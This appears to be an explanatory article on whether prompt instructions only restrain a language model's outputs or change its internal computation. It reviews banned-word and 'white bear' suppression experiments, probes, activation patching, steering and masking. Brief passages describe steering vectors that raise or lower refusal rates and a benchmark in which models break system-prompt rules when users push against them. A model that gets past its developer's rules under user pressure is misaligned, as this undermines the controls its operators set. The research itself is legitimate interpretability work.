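# Whether prompting constrains a language model's outputs without changing its internal dynamics

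## What a prompt changes in a language model and what it leaves alone

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern this calculation. The prompt is the text the model is given to continue. It can include instructions, examples and earlier conversation, and it often opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from a developer.

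Developers use prompts to prevent behavior as well as to obtain it. If a company writes "do not give legal advice" into a system prompt, a model that would otherwise have given such advice will mostly decline. Researchers disagree about whether an instruction like this changes the process inside the model that produces the advice, or leaves that process running and only keeps the advice out of the output.

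### One prompt, followed through the model

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) assembled 2,500 questions with obvious one-word answers and put each to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights in 28 layers. One question asks for the capital of France. The plain version gives the instruction "Answer with exactly one English word" and then the question. The other version adds a ban between the instruction and the question: "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer."

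The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the token's starting description. From then on every position in the text carries its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Writing h for the residual stream, a layer of a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) performs two additions:

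h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, expresses these steps as a single sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added to it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations.

Attention moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position the model computes a query q, a key k and a value v. Position t then draws on position j with the weight

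a(t, j) = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / [sum over i ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_i / √d)]

where d is the length of the key, and it receives the values v added up in those proportions. A layer does this many times in parallel, with different learned matrices. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activations by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Attention mostly carries information around, while MLPs often do the work of recalling facts, such as which city is the capital of France.

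After the last layer the model turns the residual stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / [sum over all tokens u of exp(z(u))]

The program draws a token from the output distribution, appends that token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

Rana also applied the final readout to the intermediate layers, a technique known as the logit lens. Up to layer 21 (counting from 0), the expected answer has almost no probability, with or without the ban. It emerges in layers 22 to 27, where the ban also starts to make a visible difference. The lens only translates activations into next-word predictions, so the earlier layers may still hold information about Paris that it doesn't show.

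### What the instruction reaches

With θ for the weights, s for the instruction, x for the user's query and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the prompted model is a conditional distribution:

p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θ(y₁ | s, x) × p_θ(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × …

Given an instruction s and a query x, a language model with weights θ assigns an output y the probability p_θ(y | s, x). Without the instruction, the probability is p_θ(y | x). The weights are the same in both cases. The instruction is part of the input, like the query, and nothing in the formula marks it as a rule.

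The ban can affect activations only at its own position and later ones. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. In Rana's prompt, the words "Answer with exactly one English word" come before the ban, so their activations are identical in both versions. The question comes after the ban, so its activations can differ from the first attention step onward, as can those at the final position, where the model produces its answer.

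Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how much a prompt changes a model's activations in six models, three of which also take images. They held the content constant, changed only the question about it (for example, from the topic of a story to its emotion), and compared the activations at the last input token. The normalized squared distance between the activations was 0.0001 to 0.01 in early layers, grew almost steadily with depth, and reached 0.1 to 1 at the top.

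According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models combine ordinary attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text, which engineers sometimes call "fast weights". *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) makes explicit that this summary belongs to one particular text and that the trained weights θ stay fixed. Despite its name, the summary therefore counts as an activation in the terms used here.

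An ordinary model's weights, θ, stay exactly the same before, during and after a prompt. The exceptions are research systems. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, let a model update one matrix in its MLP blocks after each stretch of input, typically 512 to 1,024 tokens, so the model changes some of its trained weights in response to a long prompt while processing it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) goes further and has a model edit its weights deliberately.

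### Four ways to control a model

Prompting is one of several ways to keep a model from producing certain outputs. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by whether they act on the input, the weights, the activations or the logits.

| Method | What the developer changes | What stays fixed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output masking | The logits of forbidden tokens | Weights, and the activations at that step | Remove the mask |
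| Prompting | The input text | Weights | Remove the text |
| Activation steering | Activations, by direct editing | Weights and input text | Stop editing |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Input text | Restore a saved copy or train again |

Activation steering adds a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is commonly computed by averaging activations over prompts that produce a wanted behavior and subtracting the average over prompts that produce the opposite. Computing it from refusals and compliant answers gives a vector that can make a model refuse more or less often.

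Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the model's weights, θ, until the wanted outputs become more probable. The adjustment can change the model's behavior on any prompt, including one that doesn't mention a rule. In a hybrid of prompting and fine-tuning, a trainer leaves θ unchanged and learns vectors to place before the text (a soft prompt) or at every layer (a prefix).

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, use the analogy of a ball rolling across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the ball's starting point, and steering pushes the ball as it rolls. They rate fine-tuning as hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights unchanged as easy to reverse. The analogy is a good guide to where each method acts, but it doesn't settle how much a new starting point changes the ball's path, which is the main question in the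 dispute.

### Masking compared with prompting

Masking is the clearest case of constraining a model's outputs without changing its internal dynamics, so it is a useful standard for judging prompts. The decoding program sets the logit of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and rescales the other tokens' probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.2, "France" 0.12 and everything else 0.08. Masking "Paris" leaves a total of 0.4, so every other probability grows by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5. "Lyon" rises to 0.5, "France" to 0.3 and the rest to 0.2. "Lyon" is now the most probable answer, although it is wrong, because it was second to "Paris" before the mask. It is still five-thirds as probable as "France", because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between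 their logits, and the network computes the same logits with or without the mask.

A prompt that bans "Paris" instead makes the model compute a new residual stream and, from it, a new logit for every token. The resulting probabilities might be 0.1 for "Paris", 0.15 for "Lyon", 0.05 for "France" and 0.7 for everything else, including an answer such as "Lutetia" (the city's Roman name) that was very unlikely before. "Lyon" is now three times as probable as "France", a ratio that rescaling the old distribution could not produce.

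A prompt also doesn't guarantee compliance. Rana looked at questions where the forbidden word had a probability of at least 0.8 before the ban. When the model complied, the ban cut the average probability of the word's first token from 0.93 to 0.22. When the model failed to comply, that probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.86. A mask would have reduced it to zero every time. However, a mask's guarantee covers only "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers" (*Decode-Time Grammars*, 2026).

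Over a longer answer, even masking stops being a pure filter. Suppose a model opens with "It's" 60 percent of the time and "Sorry" 40 percent of the time, and that "It's" leads to "Paris" 90 percent of the time while "Sorry" never does. Generating many answers and discarding those that contain "Paris" leaves 6 percent of the original answers opening with "It's" and 40 percent opening with "Sorry", so about 13 percent of the remaining answers open with "It's". With a token-by-token mask that blocks "Paris", the model still opens with "It's" 60 percent of the time, because that word is allowed, and then has to continue in a way it would rarely have chosen.

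*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states this gap formally, and *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) develops sampling methods to reduce it. The gap matters in practice because commercial services use this kind of masking to make models write valid computer formats. A mask doesn't change the model's computation at the step where it acts, but the forced token becomes input for the next step and so changes the computation at every later one. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes how a run of forced tokens can lead a model through text to which it assigns very low probability.

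### Three meanings of "internal dynamics"

The claim that a prompt constrains outputs without changing a model's internal dynamics can be about weights, activations or tendencies. It is true of the weights in ordinary models, and no experiment is needed to show this. But it is false of activations. The logits are computed from activations, so a prompt that changed no activations could not change the output, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured the change directly.

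A tendency is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way over a stated range of prompts, including prompts that lack the constraint. For a behavior B and a range of prompts D, it is the average probability of B over the prompts in D. Whether an instruction changes a tendency therefore depends on D. The tendency cannot change if D contains only prompts without the instruction, because θ hasn't changed, but it plainly changes if D contains only the exact prompt that the developer tested, because the model now behaves differently on that prompt.

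Two models told not to say "Paris" could avoid the word equally often in testing but behave differently when the questions are unfamiliar, when a long conversation follows the instruction, or when a user pushes against it. One model might work out "Paris" as usual before a late signal suppresses the word. In the other, the instruction might redirect the computation early, so that "Paris" never becomes a candidate. The first model would probably slip when something weakens the late signal, while the second would probably slip for other reasons, if at all. This difference is why the dispute isn't only about words, and why researchers examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

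### Reading and replacing activations

Two tools do most of that work. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text or of the situation:

prediction = g(W·h + b)

A researcher fits W and b on labeled examples, and g turns the result into a class or a number. In the Paris case, a researcher could train a probe to identify the correct capital from the model's activations, then apply it while the model follows the ban. If the probe still identifies "Paris", the information can still be decoded from the activations.

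A probe can find information in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues stress that activations can carry leftover information that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target. One check is to compare the probe's performance with that of the same kind of probe trained on random labels. Another is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the model may still use the information, because it may hold it in more than one place.

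Activation patching tests causes directly. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, lets that run finish, and measures how the output changes, for example in the probability of one word. Rana did this for 250 questions, copying the residual stream at the answer position from the run without the ban into the run with the ban, one layer at a time.

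In layers 0 to 17, the swap changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In the cases where the model had complied, the swap raised that probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The increase at layer 27 is expected, because only the readout follows that layer, so inserting the old activations there must bring back the old output. The small changes in the early layers are also hard to interpret, because a swap at one position leaves the ban intact at the others, and later layers can still retrieve it from there through attention. The experiment does establish that the ban's effect at the answer position builds up late.

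Cheng and Kriegeskorte estimated a general rule for turning a model's activations under one question into its activations under another. When they used patching to apply the rule at a single layer, on content they had not used to fit it, the model's answers moved toward those for the other question. The changes that a prompt makes to activations therefore help produce the new behavior.

### Three views

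The views in the dispute all accept these facts and differ over what they say about tendencies.

On the restraint view, a prompt makes a behavior less likely to appear in the output, but the inclination toward it persists inside the model. Rana leans toward this view, concluding that the model's baseline inclination toward a forbidden word "largely persists despite the constraint".

According to the computation view, a prompt reorganizes the model's intermediate computation around the instructed task, so it changes the cause of the behavior and doesn't just constrain the output. Some of the evidence for this view comes from Cheng and Kriegeskorte.

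On the selection view, training leaves a model with many possible tendencies, and a prompt shifts the balance among them. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model this idea mathematically by treating a prompt as evidence about which of the concepts learned in training applies.

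## The view that a prompt restrains the output and the tendency persists

If banning a word in the prompt only restrains the output, the model's tendency to write that word should still affect what it writes. The model should then break the ban more often for a word it would almost certainly have written than for one it would rarely have written. If the ban removed the tendency, that difference should disappear.

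### Baseline probability and broken bans

Rana tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five groups, which were idioms with a missing word ("A penny for your ___"), facts, common sense, creative prompts with one clear best answer, and surreal sentences. A second language model answered each candidate question without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept the question only if the answer matched that word. The intended words in the final set range from ones Qwen would hardly ever give to ones it would nearly always give.

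Rana measures the inclination by baseline probability, P0, which the paper also calls semantic pressure. This is the probability that the answer's first word is the target word X when the prompt contains no ban. A model can write the same word in several ways, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, so the definition adds them up:

P0 = sum over spellings v of X of [ P(v | prompt) × P(word ends | prompt, v) ]

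The second factor keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "PARIS" 0.05, and the word ends there 99 percent of the time, P0 is 0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.84. P0 is for a single question, and its average over many questions is a tendency in the sense defined earlier, for prompts without the ban.

With the ban in the prompt, Rana drew 16 answers to each question, 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever the forbidden word appeared. A logistic curve summarizes the result:

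p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At P0 = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, which gives a predicted violation rate of 6.5 percent. At P0 = 0.9, it is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, which gives 39 percent. The measured rates were 5 percent for questions with P0 below 0.2 and 44 percent for questions with P0 of 0.8 or more. The agreement is better than it looks because Qwen's baseline probabilities are rarely intermediate, so many questions probably lie close to 0 or 1, where the curve gives 5 and 45 percent.

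The prediction holds, at least on average. Without the ban, the violation rate would be roughly P0, so at P0 = 0.9 the ban cuts violations from about 90 percent to 39. Strong inclinations still lead to violations far more often than weak ones. P0 accounts for most of the differences between the averages of the five P0 ranges, but only a small part of the variation between single answers.

P0 still predicts what the model does when the ban is present. Rana reads this as a baseline inclination that persists under the ban, but P0 comes from the prompt without the ban, so the ban could not have changed it.

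Some of the violations at high P0 may come from a conflict between two instructions and have little to do with a hidden pull toward the banned word. Rana's prompt requires the model to answer with exactly one word, and the ban removes the obvious answer. A model that obeys the ban must give a worse answer, and the higher P0 is, the fewer acceptable alternatives there probably are. The model may therefore break the ban to answer the question correctly.

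In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a list of related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the game in Italian, using 194 cards. Gemma 3 4B used at least one listed word in 52.1 percent of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the list, and in 2.6 percent when the prompt banned those words. For gpt-oss-20b, the ban reduced the rate from 55.2 to 16.0 percent when the model answered directly, and from 45.9 to 1.0 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. In Rana's data, questions with a similar baseline (P0 between 0.4 and 0.6) had a violation rate of 21 percent. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differ and Taboo leaves more room in how to answer, but it suggests that baseline probability alone doesn't determine how often a ban fails.

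Another result from the same experiment fits poorly with the view that a prompt only restrains the output. Candussio and colleagues also blocked the listed words by masking, then asked eight people to guess the targets from the descriptions. The participants guessed correctly from 38.1 percent of the descriptions written under masking or similar blocking, and from 23.4 percent of those written when a prompt banned the words. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the prompted models became overcautious and left out useful information, which would mean that the ban changed more than the choice of a few words.

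A case from programming is closer to Rana's conclusion. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models obeyed constraints more than 99 percent of the time when the constraints matched their usual way of writing code. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower when the constraints went against those habits. One such habit is writing a web page's formatting rules directly into its components. Programmers have other ordinary ways to style a page, so the lower compliance is less likely to come from a lack of alternatives here, and more likely to come from a persisting inclination.

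### Pushes for and against the word in the last layers

A model's outputs can't show whether it still tends toward "Paris" when it obeys the prompt. Rana's measurements inside the model are better evidence, though not conclusive, and they are the best support for the restraint view.

Rana used the logit lens to track the forbidden word's probability through the layers for questions of equal P0. Without the ban, the probability follows almost the same path whether the model would later obey the ban or fail. With the ban, it keeps rising to the final layer when the model fails, but peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model obeys. So even when the model complies, the word emerges as a candidate before something pushes its probability back down.

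Rana next asked which components do the pushing. Since the residual stream is a sum, the final logit of a word splits into separate contributions from every attention and MLP block, provided one treats the final rescaling as fixed. This technique is called direct logit attribution. In layers 22 to 27, the MLPs raise the forbidden word's logit whether or not the prompt contains a ban, and whether or not the model obeys it. For questions with P0 of 0.8 or more, the contributions in layer 27 under the ban were:

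| Outcome | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model failed | +12.4 | −0.8 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem of a strong tendency under weak restraint, because Rana gives the contributions to the forbidden word only. A positive number doesn't establish that the MLPs still favored that word over other answers. If layer 27 adds 9.7 to the logit of "Paris" but 12 to that of "Lutetia", it favors "Lutetia".

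Without the ban, the two groups of questions had nearly identical contributions. They diverged only under the ban, mostly in the MLPs, the components that often recall facts. This pattern would be unexpected if the ban left recall unchanged and blocked the answer afterwards.

Patching confirms that the instruction acts inside the model. The swap that brought back the forbidden word when the model had obeyed made the word less probable when the model had disobeyed, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. In the cases of disobedience, the late activations made the word more probable with the ban than without it, apparently because the ban itself named "Paris".

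How often the ban raises the word's probability depends on the sample. Rana's patching sample took 50 questions from each of five ranges of P0, half of them failures where possible, so it overrepresents failures at low P0, where the ban tends to raise the word's probability. In the full set, 438 of the 624 failures had a P0 of 0.8 or more. Across all failures, the ban raised the word's probability in 27 percent, lowered it by more than 0.1 in 40 percent, and made little difference in the rest. It raised the probability in 13 percent of the successes.

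These comparisons are partly circular. Rana classes a question as a failure if the model's most probable answer under the ban contains the forbidden word, so failures are by definition cases where the word remained probable. Even if a ban lowered the word's probability by a random amount on each question, sorting the questions by outcome would show small reductions in the failures and large ones in the successes. At high P0 the average reduction was 0.19 in failures and 0.90 in successes, and some of that gap must come from the sorting.

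Rana acknowledges the problem but argues that it can't explain why the ban raised the word's probability in low-P0 failures, by 0.41 on average. The sorting explains more of this increase than Rana allows. A word that starts below 0.2 will seldom become the top answer unless its probability rises, so nearly every failure in that range has to show an increase. It is more informative that such failures occurred at all, on 62 of 1,004 questions, because their increases are enough to cancel the small reductions elsewhere in the range. Averaged over successes and failures, the ban left the probability of a low-P0 word practically unchanged, while it lowered that of a high-P0 word by about 0.56.

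The final position in the prompt attended to the forbidden word, and to the words "Do not", to almost the same extent in failures and successes. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes, so this pattern, though a plausible explanation, does not account for the failures. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, for which Rana reran all the experiments after finding errors in the first. The first version had treated the pattern as a sign of failure without checking how often it occurred in successes.

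### Reading a forbidden concept from activations

Another argument for the restraint view starts from a 1987 experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to talk for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. According to Millisecond's *White Bear Suppression Procedure*, a description of the test for users of psychology software, the participants generally failed to suppress the thought, and afterward they thought of white bears more than people who had been free to do so from the start.

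Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears, and wrote 136 short tasks such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each task had five versions. The first didn't mention the concept, the second had an instruction to include it, and the third had an instruction not to mention it. The fourth banned a description of the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", without naming it. The fifth banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

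For each concept, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes to distinguish text about the concept from similar text without it, scoring each input from 0 to 1. They then applied the probes to the model's activations under each version of the task. At the positions of the words that name the concept, the scores from layer 8 to the last layer were 0.87 to 0.90 when the prompt asked for the concept, 0.82 to 0.86 when it banned the concept, and 0.14 to 0.28 when it left the concept out.

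A full white bear effect would have put the banned concept above the requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati found this in a few places, such as layer 3 at the last position of the prompt, but not consistently. Usually the mentioned concept ranked highest, followed closely by the suppressed one and then the absent one. They conclude that suppression leaves a concept highly recoverable without making it more prominent than an ordinary mention would.

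The difficulty is that a prompt banning any mention of white bears contains the words "white bear". At layer 0 in Ramnauth and Scassellati's own results, the probes scored the banned concept and the requested concept identically, at 0.802. No attention has taken place at that point, so a token's embedding is the same whether the words before it are "include" or "do not mention". A large part of the signal therefore comes from the presence of the words rather than the prohibition.

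Ramnauth and Scassellati included the indirect ban to address this objection. Its average score across layers in Llama was 0.55, compared with 0.77 for a direct mention and 0.14 for no mention. The scores followed the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. These results rule out simple repetition of the name as the explanation. But "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still describes a white bear, so a good probe for white bears should respond to it. Isolating the effect of the prohibition would require a prompt that brings up the concept without requesting or forbidding it, and none of the five versions does this.

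The result also depends on which positions in the text are probed. The banned concept remained readable through almost the entire model when results were averaged over all positions, including those of the ban. At the last position, the gap between the banned and absent concepts was largest in layer 3, at 0.28, and shrank in deeper layers. The lasting signal may therefore be mostly at the words of the ban. These results don't show whether the model uses this information when it writes.

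The attention results were mixed. On average, the model directed slightly less attention to the concept's words when told to avoid them than when asked to include them. Some individual attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) did the opposite, most clearly one in layer 14. Those heads may help the model keep track of what it must avoid, though Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't intervene on them to test this.

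### Traces in the finished text

If a banned concept remains active and influences the writing, it should leave traces in the output even when the model avoids the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati counted explicit mentions of the concept and measured how similar each output was to it in meaning.

| Version of the task | Outputs that name the concept | Mean similarity | Outputs analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
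| Concept absent | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Concept requested | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Direct ban | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| Indirect ban | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
| Unrelated ban | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

The two rates could only be zero because, according to their methods section, Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named a prohibited concept from the analyses of suppression. They nevertheless present the zeros as perfect obedience. The last column is consistent with this exclusion, since 33 outputs are missing for the direct ban and 28 for the indirect one. If all of them broke the ban, the true rates were about 8 and 7 percent, not far below the 10 percent for tasks that didn't mention the concept.

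The evidence for leakage is that, in matched comparisons, outputs under a direct ban scored 0.012 higher on similarity to the concept than outputs without one. The difference is statistically reliable but about a tenth of the 0.120 increase produced by asking the model to include the concept. In an example from Ramnauth and Scassellati, when told not to mention self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead.

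However, the instruction "do not mention flowers" raised the text's similarity to white bears more than "do not mention white bear" did. The difference was 0.0115 in matched comparisons. Adding any ban may change an answer's style or content in a way that affects this measure. Compared with the flower ban, the white bear ban steered the text away from white bears.

The exclusions also make this result hard to interpret. Outputs that named the concept were dropped from the banned groups but kept in the control groups, where they raised the average. A fair comparison would remove them from both. Without that comparison, the 0.012 shift is weak evidence that a suppressed concept keeps shaping what the model writes.

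### Rebound after distracting text

If a tendency persists under a ban, it might return when the ban weakens. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 prompts of the form "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." After the ban they inserted up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, which was either on the same topic, bland filler, or a repetition of what came before. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token.

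Their measure of rebound compares that probability with its value after the longest distractions:

rebound(ℓ) = log₂ p(forbidden word | distraction of length ℓ) − average log₂ p(forbidden word) at the longest 5 percent of lengths

A rebound of 3 bits means the word is 8 times (2³) as probable as it is at the far end. Averaged over all lengths, with negative values counted as zero, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rebound was 2.83 bits with on-topic distractions and 0.31 bits with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound, with 0.09 bits for on-topic text.

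Mann and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that the ban backfired. They reason that the ban has little effect after a very long distraction, so the probability at that point is the model's natural one. But even with the longest distractions, the prompt still contains the word, and language models commonly repeat words they have recently processed. Any mention of sheep, forbidding or not, could make "sheep" more probable for a while. Mann and colleagues also wrote matching prompts without the ban, but those prompts don't contain the word either.

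The timing doesn't fit the return of a suppressed tendency either. If the ban suppressed the word and then weakened, the word's probability should start low and rise as the distraction gets longer. Instead, in nearly every case, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distraction lengths. This early peak and decline look more like priming by the prompt's recent mention of the word. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes rebound as intensifying with longer distractions.

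This also makes the parallel with people weaker than the title implies. Wegner's participants thought of white bears more often after the instruction ended, and more often than a comparison group. In the model experiment, the ban stays in the prompt throughout, and each model serves as its own comparison. The models also didn't write anything. A rise of 10 bits multiplies a probability by 1,024, which can take a word from one in a billion to about one in a million without anyone seeing it in an answer.

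Mann and colleagues provide more useful evidence from inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where they switched off more than a thousand attention heads one at a time and recorded the effect on the forbidden word. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. As in Rana's patching, the same prompt triggers computation that both promotes and suppresses the forbidden word.

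### Larger and newer models

The models in these experiments have at most 20 billion weights, and those used by Rana and by Ramnauth and Scassellati have 7 or 8 billion. Larger models may be better at obeying a ban. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) compared models of several sizes in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, using conversations designed to lead toward a topic that the system prompt had banned. They use "natural tendency" to mean the rate at which a model raises the topic without the ban.

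| Model | Raises the topic without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes-7B after fine-tuning | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B after fine-tuning | 34% | 15% |

All the models have the same baseline, but the effect of the ban ranges from slightly harmful to a reduction of more than half. For the last two rows, Castricato and colleagues fine-tuned the OpenHermes models on pairs of answers, one that raised a forbidden topic and a revised one that avoided it. This left the baseline unchanged but made the ban work. Training can therefore change how well a model obeys an instruction to avoid a topic without changing how strongly it leans toward that topic. Rana's curve describes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a model with the same baseline probabilities could have a much flatter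 one.

In newer models, size alone does not explain how reliably a model follows its prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models keep to rules in the system prompt when users make conflicting requests. GPT 5.4 followed simply worded rules 98.4 percent of the time, while Qwen 3 235B followed them only 33.1 percent of the time. These rates do not show what happens inside a model when it obeys.

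*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, provides the closest evidence on larger models. The models copied a sentence while following an instruction to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The researchers measured how closely the activations during copying matched a vector for that word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most represented it more strongly than words the prompt hadn't mentioned.

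In the final layer, the trace of the word was still above the baseline in the older Claude 3 models but had faded to the baseline in newer ones such as Opus 4.1. A concept in these newer models could therefore be present in the middle layers and have essentially no effect on the output. Of the results on larger models, this one looks most like a thought held back from expression.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a simpler explanation. Some attention heads probably draw on earlier text fairly indiscriminately, and so carry a trace of any word in the prompt to later positions. The instruction matters too, since merely remarking "I don't often think about" the word had much less effect than telling the model not to think about it. But a model copying an unrelated sentence had no inclination to write about aquariums before the prompt mentioned them. The trace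 came from the prompt, so it can't be a tendency from training that the prompt failed to remove.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 25 open models with up to 744 billion weights. When told not to think about a concept, most of the models represented it no more strongly than when the prompt contained no such instruction, though a weak trace remained in some.

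## The view that a prompt changes the computation itself

On the computation view, a new prompt changes what the model computes. A researcher who looks for "Paris" inside a model told not to say it assumes instead that the model computes its usual answer and then withholds it. A theorem that treats a prompt as a temporary change of weights supports the computation view, as do measurements of how a new question rearranges a model's activations.

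### A prompt rewritten as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) tried to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They proved that one can remove the prompt without changing a transformer block's output by adjusting the block's MLP weights in a particular way. The simplest version of the proof ignores the residual stream, so the MLP receives only attention's output.

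Let x be the token at the current position and C the context, meaning the rest of the prompt. Attention passes the vector A(C, x) to the MLP when the context is present and A(x) when it is absent. The MLP multiplies this vector by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies further operations f:

output with context = f(W·A(C, x) + b)

output without context = f(W·A(x) + b)

The difference δA = A(C, x) − A(x) is everything the context contributes at this position. To get the first output without the context, it is enough to find a correction ΔW for which

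(W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(C, x)

Subtracting W·A(x) from both sides leaves ΔW·A(x) = W·δA. Many matrices satisfy this equation, because it specifies only what ΔW does to the single vector A(x). Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Anything that ΔW did to directions perpendicular to A(x) would add to that sum without helping, so the smallest solution does nothing to them:

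ΔW = (W·δA)·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) produces the factor A(x)ᵀ·A(x), which equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator, leaving W·δA as required. The formula works only when A(x) is nonzero. The correction is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it has rank 1, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

For a small example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). Then δA = (0, 1), W·δA is also (0, 1), and ‖A(x)‖² = 1. The correction ΔW is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), which is a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). This new matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), the same output W produces when the context is present.

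A real block also adds the output of attention directly to the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. Changing W can't restore that part, so the full theorem also adds δA to the MLP's final bias. The theorem extends to a stack of blocks by induction, because once the first corrected block gives the right output, the next block receives the right input and can be corrected in the same way.

### Tests and extensions

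Dherin and colleagues tested the theorem on small transformers trained to do linear regression from examples. Each prompt contained input-output pairs from a hidden linear function, then a new input whose output the model had to predict. In a 10-layer model, the outputs of the blocks with the context and of the corrected blocks without it agreed to about one part in a million. Because the theorem was already proved, this result mainly confirms that the algebra holds despite a computer's rounding errors.

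Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. In a one-layer model, they computed the equivalent correction as the prompt grew by one example at a time. They also fine-tuned the same MLP matrix on the same examples by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Both procedures lowered the test error at a similar rate, and their changes to the matrix pointed in similar directions. In this setting, then, the prompt has roughly the same effect as training. The setting is narrow, however, because each input was only two numbers and the model was trained only for this kind of task.

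Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one step at a time. As the prompt grew, each new example changed the attention model's correction less and less, while the recurrent model's correction kept fluctuating. They suggest this is one reason recurrent networks learn poorly from prompts. But the theorem holds for both designs, so the difference must come from how each computes δA, and the theorem takes δA as given.

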